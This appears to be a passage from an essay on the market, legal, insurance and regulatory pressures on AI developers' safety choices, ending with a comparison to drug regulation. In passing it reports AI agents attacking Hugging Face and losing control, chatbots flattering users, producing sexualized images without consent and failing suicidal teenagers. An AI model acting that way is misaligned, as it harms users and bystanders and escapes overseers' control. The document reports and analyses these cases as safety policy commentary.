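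Some of the largest buyers of Anthropic's stock also have a direct interest in the company moving quickly. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and four other technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of stock alongside the public sale. Most of them supply chips or computing, so they earn more when Anthropic trains and runs more models. Their stock carries no votes, but they could decline to invest next time.

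Anthropic doesn't currently need its investors to invest again. Mowshowitz calculated that it had $131 billion on hand even before the sale, and investors can't withhold money they have already invested. Their remaining leverage is the share price, which affects how cheaply the company can raise more money and how much its employees' stock is worth.

### The share price on November 30

Anthropic's shares closed at $91.88 on the last trading day before Amodei announced the delay and opened at $96.62 on the day of the announcement, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up*. They later traded at $98.85, about 7.6 percent above the previous close. Investors may have liked the delay, but the price rise alone doesn't prove it.

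That same day, the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes as of the close of trading. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explained that funds tracking an index have to buy the shares it contains. Other traders often buy first in the hope of selling to them. *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices* (Wang, 2026) cited an estimate that index funds could buy more than $19 billion of Anthropic's shares in the first month. AI shares in general were also recovering. MarketBeat listed the index addition and the recovery as good news for Anthropic's shares and the delay as neutral.

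A stock doesn't always rise when it joins an index. SpaceX fell nearly 7 percent on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100 in July. So investors may have welcomed the essay a little, or at least not minded it, but nobody can separate their reaction to it from the rest of the day's trading.

The delay was also already public, because Anthropic had disclosed it on October 26, more than three weeks before anyone could trade the shares on an exchange. Amodei's essay added the length of the delay and the transfer of more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, which Mathur also reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Investors who paid $83 had probably already allowed for most of what they thought the delay would cost them.

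A realistic cost would also be too small to see in the share price. Anthropic had about 13.1 billion shares after the offering, so a 1 percent move from $91.88 changes its market value by about $12 billion. Losing 1 percent of revenue for six weeks would cost $78 million, about 150 times less. The shares reached $121.04 on December 3, up roughly 32 percent in a week, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investor site. With swings that large, only a very strong reaction would be visible in a single day's price, and there was no sign of a strong negative one.

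### Shareholder proposals

Shareholders can also ask for safety directly, by putting a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. Most such proposals are advisory, so a board can ignore one even if it wins. At four large technology companies, these AI proposals all lost:

| Company and year | What the proposal asked for | Approximate support |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | A report on misinformation made with AI | 21% |
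| Alphabet, 2024 | A report on misinformation made with AI | 18% |
| Meta, 2024 | A report on misinformation made with AI | 17% |
| Amazon, 2024 | A board committee on AI and human rights | 10% |

The vote totals at Meta and Alphabet understate support among shareholders other than the founders. If Zuckerberg cast his roughly 60 percent of Meta's votes against the proposal, more than 40 percent of the other votes were in favor. If Page and Brin voted against the proposal at Alphabet, more than a third of the other votes there were in favor.

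But founder control can't explain the results at Microsoft and Amazon, where no founder holds a majority and the proposals lost heavily. Large funds cast many of the votes at such companies, and they often side with management. The requests were also modest. Three were for a report and one was for a committee, so passing them wouldn't have required any company to hold back a product.

### Earnings targets, debt and injuries at work

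AI companies are too few and too new to show how investor pressure affects safety, but researchers have studied this in other industries by counting worker injuries.

In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) compared federal injury records from individual American workplaces with stock analysts' profit forecasts for the companies that owned them. They focused on companies that exactly met or barely beat the forecast, because managers there are the most likely to have cut corners to reach it. Injury rates at those companies were about 5 to 15 percent higher than at companies that missed the forecast or beat it comfortably. For a company with 40 injuries a year, that would mean two to six more a year.

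The companies that just met their targets had also given employees more work and cut discretionary spending, which may explain the extra injuries. The link between meeting investors' expectations and injuries was weaker where unions were stronger and where insurance premiums rose more steeply after injuries, both of which make injuries more costly for the company.

Debt has a similar effect. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found that injury rates rose with a company's debt and after unexpected losses of cash, and fell after windfalls. This agrees with Rose's finding that less profitable airlines had more accidents. The paper also found that companies with more injuries were worth substantially less, so skimping on safety didn't obviously serve shareholders.

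Private equity buyouts offer a way to study the pressure of public markets. In a buyout, an investment firm purchases a whole company, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and the company's shares stop trading. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates fell by more than a tenth after buyouts of publicly traded companies and stayed lower, although research on debt suggests they should have risen. Injury rates did not fall consistently after buyouts of companies that were already private. The most natural explanation is that managers who no longer had to please the stock market every quarter could spend more on safety, and that this outweighed the effect of the debt.

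Anthropic has just moved in the opposite direction, from private ownership to the stock market. These studies suggest that its managers will now feel more pressure to skimp, especially in a quarter when they are close to missing a forecast. The founders' voting control prevents outside shareholders from dismissing them, but their employees' stock can still lose value.

Workplace injuries are an imperfect stand-in for product risks, though. An employer pays for many injuries through insurance premiums and lost work, whereas a dangerous AI model can hurt people with no connection to the company. Injuries are also common enough to count every year, so a warehouse manager who cuts safety spending will probably see the results soon. An AI developer could skimp on safety for years before a rare disaster revealed it. Both differences suggest investor pressure would do more harm at an AI company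 than these studies found, although nobody has measured it there.

### Which safeguards customers want

Amodei has long argued that safety is good for business. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarized a Fortune interview in which he said businesses want models they can understand and easily control. If he is right, customers should reward a careful developer even when no law requires that care.

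Customers have the means to influence Anthropic. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can stop buying at any time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The five customers' share comes to roughly $8 billion. But no single customer provided more than 10 percent, whereas two customers had together provided nearly a quarter of revenue in 2025, so each customer now has less influence than the largest ones had a year earlier.

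Customers have obtained safeguards when they were the ones at risk. In 2023 companies including JPMorgan and Samsung restricted their employees' use of ChatGPT, partly because they feared that confidential information would leak. That August OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise and promised not to train its models on Enterprise customers' data. OpenAI made this change because a large group of buyers wouldn't have used the product otherwise. But the safeguard protected the buyers' own secrets, and a bank has much less reason to insist on a filter that stops strangers from making a weapon.

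Customers may even resent such a filter, because it sometimes blocks harmless work. Users complained that early versions of Claude refused reasonable requests, and when Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it advertised the new models as much less likely to do so. Fewer mistaken refusals benefit everyone if dangerous requests still fail. But customers notice every mistaken refusal and never see the attacks that a filter prevents, so their complaints only push developers to loosen the filter.

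Customers have pressed OpenAI both to withdraw a version of GPT-4o and to bring the model back. In April 2025, their complaints helped persuade the company to withdraw a version that flattered users. In August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it said was less likely to flatter users, and many users protested that they had lost a warmer companion. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Safety wasn't the main reason OpenAI had replaced the model, and the restored version was not the one withdrawn in April. Still, some customers clearly wanted a quality that OpenAI had been trying to reduce.

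### The Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic

The United States government has imposed the most severe penalty of any customer on a developer for its safeguards. Anthropic had a contract with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million, but refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

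In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. The designation threatened much more than the contract, because it gave other military contractors a reason to avoid Claude. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that these events might cause "material revenue losses," according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

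Anthropic kept both limits. Its revenue rose from about $4.6 billion in all of 2025 to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so the punishment didn't stop it from growing. The full contract would have been worth about 0.6 percent of those nine months' revenue. A developer with less demand for its products, or one that relied on military contractors, might have given in.

Other customers rewarded the refusal, and within days Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. OpenAI had agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems within hours of the order against Anthropic, and its users and some of its employees objected. Altman admitted that the deal had looked opportunistic, and OpenAI added clearer language against domestic surveillance to the contract.

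Public pressure changed what OpenAI agreed to sell, or at least how it described the limits. Customers and employees protested at the same time, so it is hard to say whose protests mattered more. Consumers also had a personal stake, since they might be under surveillance themselves.

A government, unlike an ordinary customer, can also regulate the developer. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, and the company switched them off for everyone to make sure it complied. The restrictions were later lifted, but a developer that has quarreled with a government customer may reasonably worry about how that government will regulate it.

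### Employees' letters and resignations

AI developers compete hard for a small number of researchers, so those researchers have more influence than most employees. The clearest case of researchers using that influence to change a product was at Google in 2018. Several thousand employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used Google's software to help analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

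Management could satisfy the employees cheaply because their demand was specific and the contract was tiny compared with Google's revenue. The concession also had limits, since Google removed the passage about weapons from its principles in February 2025.

Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI disbanded his team. After reporters revealed that departing employees risked losing their shares if they criticized the company, OpenAI dropped that condition. This gave employees more freedom to speak, but OpenAI did not announce a delay to any model in response.

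In July 2026, employees at AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei used almost the same phrase in the title of his September essay, so the letter may have helped make a slowdown respectable among executives. The letter is much harder to connect to a product change. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, also in July, and that attack is a more likely cause of the August pause than the letter.

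Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on September 8. According to Dagens PS, he wrote that AI companies were racing toward superintelligence that could improve itself and were "gambling with our lives" (translated). Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, agreed with him and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10 percent. The computer scientist Wendy Hall was shocked by such posts but suspected that some of the alarm might be marketing before the companies' share sales. Marketing is a poor explanation in Coxon's case, since he gave up his job.

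Amodei called for a slower pace four days after Coxon resigned, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after that. The company said its concern was future models that could fully automate AI research, which it expected to be able to train soon. That position is consistent, but it meant the employees' warnings led first to an essay rather than a delayed product. The pretraining delay came later, and Coxon's resignation may have contributed to it, although Amodei gave security and alignment as the reasons.

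If the most worried employees resign in protest, those who remain are less worried on average, and the next warning may have less support inside the company. Employees who only threaten to resign stay at the company, but the threat works only if many people make it together, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

### Amodei's "Race to the Top"

Amodei believes that employees can improve safety across the industry without resigning or signing letters. He thinks a company can make responsible practices a competitive advantage, so that its rivals copy them, and he calls this the "Race to the Top." He doesn't mean that a careful company should try to build powerful AI first.

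Amodei argues that recruiting can spread responsible practices. Anthropic adopts one, and a researcher with several job offers chooses Anthropic because of it. Amodei then asks the researcher to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies don't want to lose more researchers, so they adopt the practice too. Caution now helps Anthropic hire better staff, which offsets some of the cost of being cautious. Amodei thinks customers and the press sometimes have the same effect, and that all of this works best when the careful company is in the lead.

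He says he has seen this happen. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, he writes, and once a few have given their reasons, other companies almost always "become much more interested". But the passage doesn't name the practices or the rivals, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. He also isn't neutral, because the argument justifies Anthropic's existence.

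Some independent evidence supports the first half of the argument. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks tech careers, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Anthropic can evidently attract people from its rivals, but the figures don't show why the engineers moved, and a fast-growing company with rising shares would attract them anyway. Coxon is a better example, since he joined for Anthropic's safety reputation. According to The State of AI, he told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving.

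The second half, in which rivals copy the practice, is harder to establish. Safety frameworks may be an example. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google published its own framework in May 2024. But the British government had asked developers to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and sixteen companies promised frameworks at the Seoul summit the following May. Rivals may have copied Anthropic, done what governments asked, or both, and they could have done either without any pressure from recruits.

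Embedded evaluators are a more recent example. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment so quickly that he could hardly have been responding to job candidates. Public comparison with a rival seems to have been enough to prompt the promise. But the agreements OpenAI later signed gave its assessors less access than he had promised, so a company can match a rival's announcement while copying only part of the practice.

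Companies also copy one another when they loosen safety commitments. In 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower its safeguards if a rival does, and in 2026, Anthropic made its promise to pause depend on its competitive position. If recruits strongly preferred companies with firm commitments, Anthropic should have had trouble hiring after it weakened that promise, but no published figures show whether it did.

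A fair test of Amodei's claim would compare practices that job candidates can see, such as a published framework, with those they can't, such as the quality of a company's internal monitoring. If he is right, rivals should copy the visible practices sooner, even when the hidden ones prevent just as much harm. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research would be a good case to follow, because no law yet requires it and candidates can easily ask other developers whether they do the same.

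## Lawsuits, insurers and regulators

Investors, customers and employees mostly press a developer about risks to themselves. Courts, insurers and regulators can also make a developer pay for harm to strangers. The developer in the invented example launched on time because it would bear only a tenth of that harm.

Liability increases the share of the harm that a developer pays for, because victims can sue for damages after an accident. But a company worth $30 billion can pay for at most 30 percent of $100 billion in harm, whatever a jury awards. Victims also have to prove that the company caused their loss. If they could do so in only one case out of four, the company would expect to pay for about a quarter of the harm.

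Insurance makes a developer pay for expected harm before an accident happens. In the same example, an insurer that covered all the harm and could measure the developer's precautions would lower the premium by about $2 billion if the developer waited, which is more than waiting would cost. An insurer that can't tell careful developers from careless ones has to charge them the same. This creates what economists call moral hazard, because the developer saves nothing by waiting and has less reason to fear an accident than it would without insurance.

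Regulators can act before an accident happens and without estimating what it would cost. They can fine a company for taking too few precautions, keep its product off the market, or hold back its competitors' products as well. But they need the legal power to act and the knowledge to recognize a dangerous product. Without that knowledge, they may settle for rules that are easy to check.

### Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

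Character.AI, a startup, let people chat with bots that played fictional characters. In February 2024 one of its users, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, killed himself after becoming deeply attached to a bot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that it lacked proper safeguards and had responded inadequately when he wrote about harming himself (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI that August.

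| Date | Pressure | Product change |
|---|---|---|
| October 22, 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI announces hotline prompts and stricter filters for minors |
| August 26, 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI | OpenAI promises parental controls |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission questions seven chatbot companies; parents testify in the Senate | OpenAI announces age prediction on September 16 and launches parental controls on September 29 |
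| October 2025 | California enacts a law on companion chatbots; senators propose banning them for minors | Character.AI announces on October 29 that it will close open-ended chat to minors |
| November 25, 2025 | The same pressures continue | Character.AI's ban takes full effect |

OpenAI promised parental controls on the day Raine's parents sued, before the federal inquiry or the Senate hearing. The quick response suggests the company was already considering the feature, so the suit's main effect was probably to speed it up. The day before, 44 state attorneys general had also written to AI companies to warn them about harm to children.

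Character.AI took much longer to make its largest change, which was to end open-ended chat for minors. It did so a year after Garcia sued and five months after a federal judge refused to dismiss her case, citing news reports and questions from regulators. The lawsuits still contributed, because they helped create the political pressure. *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that they had spurred scrutiny from lawmakers, including those in California who passed new chatbot laws.

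Character.AI's ban was a real safety shift because it turned away a whole group of users, although by the company's own count they were fewer than 10 percent of the total. OpenAI gave up less. Its parental controls work only if a parent and child link their accounts. Its age prediction, which reached most users in January 2026, estimates whether someone is a minor and, if so, applies stricter rules without relying on parents. OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with minors but relaxed some restrictions on mental health topics a month later, according to Thubron in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*.

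Families have continued to sue. In October 2026 the parents of Mathias Habib, who died that April at 15, alleged that 23 days before his death he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and that OpenAI never alerted them. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that the parents want OpenAI to restrict children's access until an independent party verifies that ChatGPT is safe. Two adults sued around the same time, claiming that months of conversation with ChatGPT had made them psychotic, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026).

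Oregon sued OpenAI for at least $2 billion on November 17, after Florida and eight other states had filed their own suits. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026), an article on a partisan site, reports Oregon's claim that OpenAI responded to evidence of harm by launching a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. That version offered no source of help for a quarter of the more than 200 prompts that called for one, according to outside tests cited by the state. If the tests are sound, the 2025 changes left a large gap.

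A company can also fight a rule instead of changing its product. Google faces a suit alleging that its Gemini chatbot helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide. It has also joined Meta and TikTok in suing to block a California law meant to protect minors from social media addiction, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026).

### Proving the cause and collecting the money

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use and had first thought about suicide at 11, years before he used the product. Orlins's *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, from a public defender's newsletter that sides with the family, reports that OpenAI also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. The family says in its complaint that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of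 them with more than 90 percent confidence. Those records may help prove carelessness, because they show what OpenAI could have known, but they can't establish whether he would have lived if the company had stepped in.

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided what had caused those deaths. Garcia had also sued Google because of its ties to Character.AI, and this gave the families a defendant that could certainly pay. Google had signed a $2.7 billion licensing deal with the company and rehired its founders, as Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* explains.

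Character.AI was bankrupt by October, after the lawsuits and "significant revenue struggles" (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). It is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed. A bankrupt company has little money to compensate later victims, and the threat of further damages does little to deter it.

Causation would be harder to prove in a catastrophe than in these cases, which each have one victim, one company and a complete record of the conversation. If someone used a model to help make a biological weapon, the victims would have to show that the model gave the attacker help they couldn't have found elsewhere. The developer would blame the attacker, and the damages might be many times what it could pay.

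### Grok and the regulators

Elon Musk's company xAI had shown little interest in restraint before January 2026. In August 2025 it launched a video generator with a "spicy" setting for sexual material. At the end of December, users of X, the social network that xAI owns, began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, including children, and Grok posted the results publicly.

On January 9, X limited the feature to paying subscribers. Over the next three days, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue. California's attorney general announced an investigation on January 14. That day, X said it would stop everyone, including subscribers, from using Grok on X to edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing.

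The official threats are a good explanation for this second change. The public was already angry on January 9, when X put the feature behind a subscription instead of removing it. X also said it would block people from generating such images from scratch in places where that was illegal. Public anger wouldn't be limited to those places, so the choice to block by location suggests that xAI was responding to the law. It may also have feared losing its place in Apple's and Google's app stores, since three senators had asked both companies to remove the app.

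The threats worked quickly but only partly. In February, Reuters reporters found that fewer of the images were appearing publicly, but the chatbot would still make sexualized pictures of people in private, even after the reporters told it that those people had not consented. The restriction was also a much smaller sacrifice for xAI than holding back a whole model would have been.

### What the AI laws require

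The threats against xAI relied mostly on laws about online safety and sexual images. American laws written for frontier AI mainly require developers to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, equal to about 20 minutes of OpenAI's revenue at its recent pace.

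New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027, and will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban. Illinois's SB 315 resembles the California law and adds independent audits.

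The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect their models' weights. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue and to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If Anthropic's revenue continued at its third-quarter pace for a year, a 3 percent fine would be about $2 billion.

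No public record shows that any of these four laws has stopped a frontier model or forced a developer to change one, but New York's law has not yet taken effect and the Commission has had its new powers for only a few months. Officials have used other powers to stop products. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and brought it back four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and an age check. The American export restrictions of June 2026 also took two Anthropic models off the market temporarily.

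President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on September 29, 2026. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump described it as "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI still cited the accord when it let in outside assessors that November.

The voluntary Accord calls for an outside auditor, which California's SB 53 doesn't require. A company risks embarrassment if it ignores either one. Ignoring the Accord could also anger the president, and violating SB 53 could also bring a fine, though one too small to matter much to the company. The voluntary Accord and the mandatory law therefore differ less than those labels suggest, at least until a court penalizes a company.

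### What insurers will cover

In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, published forms that let them exclude generative AI from ordinary business insurance. The broadest removes coverage for injuries, property damage and advertising-related claims that arise from the technology. By July 31, 2026, an insurance marketplace had counted 4,078 state records of such exclusions, 2,369 of them in force, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026).

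These figures count regulatory filings, so they don't measure how many policies contain an exclusion. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reported that the insurer AIG told Illinois it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions it was requesting. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, quoted a lawyer who expected insurers to adopt exclusions quickly, though some might prefer to cover AI and charge more for it.

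The exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, such as a builder who prices a job with a chatbot. They could affect developers indirectly if customers without coverage bought less AI or asked developers to agree to pay for any harm. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that exclusions will spread to the policies that protect company directors. After the 737 MAX crashes, insurers paid the whole settlement on behalf of Boeing's directors. Without such coverage, an AI developer's directors would have a much stronger personal reason to ask about safety.

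Insurers worry about AI developers mostly because one faulty model could harm thousands of businesses at once. Normally, an insurer can count on most of its customers not having an accident in the same year. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, an insurance broker, said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but he distinguished such a loss from a failure that leads to many claims at the same time.

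Developers have little insurance compared with what they might owe. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of coverage for new AI risks, although Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) noted that the figure was in dispute. That would pay about 15 percent of what Oregon alone is seeking. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reported that OpenAI was considering using investors' money for claims its insurance didn't cover, and that Anthropic was already using its own funds toward a $1.5 billion settlement with authors.

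In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that its insurance might not cover all its liabilities, including those from its models' own behavior. It added that a catastrophe involving AI might exceed what any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," could cover, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Some insurers sell policies written for AI, but some of these policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Such an exclusion could rule out coverage for most of what a frontier developer sells.

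### When insurance makes companies more careful

Trout (2025) concluded in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard only if companies are taking too little care and insurers can get them to take more.

Trout found several reasons to think frontier developers take too little care to prevent catastrophes. They are racing for market share. A company that pays for safety research shares the benefits with its rivals. A disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation, so each developer would prefer the others to pay for preventing it. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident. But Trout found little evidence that the largest developers would be unable to pay for the harm they might cause, although inability to pay is the usual argument for compulsory insurance. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*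 (Trout, 2026) puts more weight on that risk and warns that a large enough catastrophe would leave these developers insolvent.

The table compares his conditions for effective insurance with the market as it stands.

| Condition | Insurance reduces harm more when | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | It is rare, severe and falls on people who aren't customers | Insurers are least willing to cover this kind |
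| Liability | The law makes clear who pays, without proof of carelessness | Victims usually have to prove a fault and its effects |
| Pace of change | Insurers can keep testing the product | Models change within months, but testing them is fairly cheap |
| Policyholder | It can't simply insure itself | The largest developers can |
| Insurer | It specializes in the risk and is independent of the company | Startups and a few specialists sell limited coverage |
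| Market | Insurers don't underprice the risk to win customers | Hardly anyone sells coverage for AI catastrophes |

Frontier AI meets few of these conditions, and Trout doesn't expect the market to fix this alone. He suggests that governments could require developers to carry insurance against catastrophes only, and forbid them to buy it from their own subsidiaries. Ideally the insurer would be a mutual, owned by the developers it insures. They would then pay for one another's accidents, so each would have a financial reason to make sure the others were careful. Neither SB 53 nor the White House Accord gives developers that incentive.

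The historical evidence is encouraging but mixed. Besides nuclear power, Trout cites workplace injuries in the United States, which fell by half between 1926 and 1945 after states had made employers clearly liable and insurers had sent in safety engineers. Factories were also modernizing in those years, so the decline can't be attributed to insurers alone. Caskey and Ozel found that steeper premiums weakened the link between profit forecasts and injuries, which gives some support to the idea that insurance can improve safety.

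Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two legal scholars, doubt that insurers will price AI coverage in a way that encourages safety. Trout answers that even crude premiums help, because they rise with the size of the business and so discourage reckless growth. That benefit is limited, because a premium based on size would not reward the hypothetical developer for its six weeks of extra safeguards. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, although it did not fund his research.

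### Paperwork or safety

Critics of all three pressures object that companies respond with documents and lawyers instead of safer products. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework supports the objection. OpenAI (2026) published it on May 28 to explain how its practices matched Californian and European requirements. The company said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and that some internal practices already went beyond the law, but it announced no new safeguards. The new framework covers loss of control over models, yet that same month OpenAI's agents began the behavior that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

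Insurance can create useless paperwork, and it can also make companies less safe. Trout describes cases in which lawyers supplied by cyber insurers kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that had been attacked, because the findings might become evidence that it had been careless. This reduced the risk of paying damages but made another attack more likely.

But documents can also expose a company. According to California, OpenAI told the state's investigators about many more losses of control over its agents than it had reported publicly. Outsiders might never have heard of the unreported ones if the state had lacked the power to demand answers. SB 53 also makes a developer's published framework legally binding, so breaking it can now lead to a penalty as well as embarrassment. According to Trout, laws that require companies to disclose data breaches pushed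 cyber insurers back toward preventing harm, because the laws made harm harder to hide.

The clearest product changes came where officials could impose a large loss or block a product, as with Grok and with ChatGPT in Italy. Disclosure rules may still lead to such changes by giving officials and victims the evidence to demand them. California's suit against OpenAI is an early test of this, because a judge can enforce an order with stronger measures than a $1 million fine.

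## Pharmaceuticals: approval before sale, lawsuits and withdrawals

Since 1938, American officials have had the power to keep a new drug off the market, and Amodei wants them to have a similar power over frontier models. Drug companies also face lawsuits, recalls and competing brands. Four episodes show these pressures more or less separately. Thalidomide led to stricter approval, poisoned Tylenol capsules put a company's reputation at risk, Vioxx ended in mass lawsuits, and a scandal over hidden trials led to new rules on disclosure.

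### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. Pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and more than 10,000 babies were born with severe deformities. That figure appears in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025), a paper arguing for AI regulation. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in Germany in November 1961.

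In September 1960, the American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide. Under the 1938 law, it had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug was safe, but it could start selling if the agency didn't object before a deadline. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the review period each time, and Merrell never put the drug on sale. The company could still give it to doctors as an experimental drug, with little supervision, and about 20,000 Americans took it.

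Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on expensive drugs that did little good. The economist Peltzman (1973) doubted in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* that Congress would have acted without thalidomide. Under the Kefauver-Harris amendments of October 1962, a company could sell a new drug only after the FDA had approved it, however long that took. The company had to prove that the drug was safe and that it worked for each claimed use. It also had to show the FDA its plans before testing a drug on people, and the agency could change or stop the tests.

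The requirement to prove that a drug works had little to do with the disaster. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, and the older safety rule had already kept it out of American pharmacies. Kefauver had been preparing a bill about something else, and it gained enough votes to pass because of the disaster. The new control over testing addressed the disaster more directly, because Merrell had exposed Americans to thalidomide through experimental use.

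Before the 1962 law, a company could support its claims with favorable reports from doctors who had tried the drug. Afterward the FDA wanted controlled trials, which compare patients who receive the drug with similar patients who don't. Congress also applied the new standard to drugs approved since 1938. Reviewers examined more than 3,400 of those products and by 1984 had found over 1,000 ineffective. Companies could have run controlled trials of these drugs earlier, but a bad result would only have reduced their sales.

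### The drugs that never appeared

Peltzman estimated what patients lost because of the law. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with an active ingredient nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate how many new drugs would have appeared without the 1962 law, Peltzman fitted a model to data from 1948 to 1962. It predicted the number of new drugs each year from earlier prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. For the years after 1962, the model predicted about 41 a year, 25 more than companies introduced. Peltzman concluded that patients lost far more by missing good drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones. He put the net cost at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

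McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on Peltzman's paper in the same journal, and economists have argued about it ever since. One objection is that introductions of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed, perhaps because chemists had made the easier discoveries. Peltzman's model accounts for that fall and predicts a recovery that never came, but it rests on only 15 yearly observations. A comparison with Britain supports him better. American companies introduced 1.13 new drugs for every British one in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 between 1966 and 1971. If easy discoveries had run out everywhere, the ratio should have stayed about the same.

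His estimate of the net cost is less certain than his estimate of the decline. He inferred what drugs were worth from what people bought, but the law's supporters believed that doctors and patients couldn't tell which drugs worked. He repeated the calculation with experts' ratings and reached the same conclusion. However, the paper leaves out safety, so its estimate doesn't include the benefit of any disaster the law prevented.

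*Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015) argues that the FDA worries too much about approving a harmful drug and too little about delaying a useful one, partly because it wants to avoid blame. The agency is less likely to be blamed for a delay, because patients who die waiting for a drug seldom know that it would have saved them.

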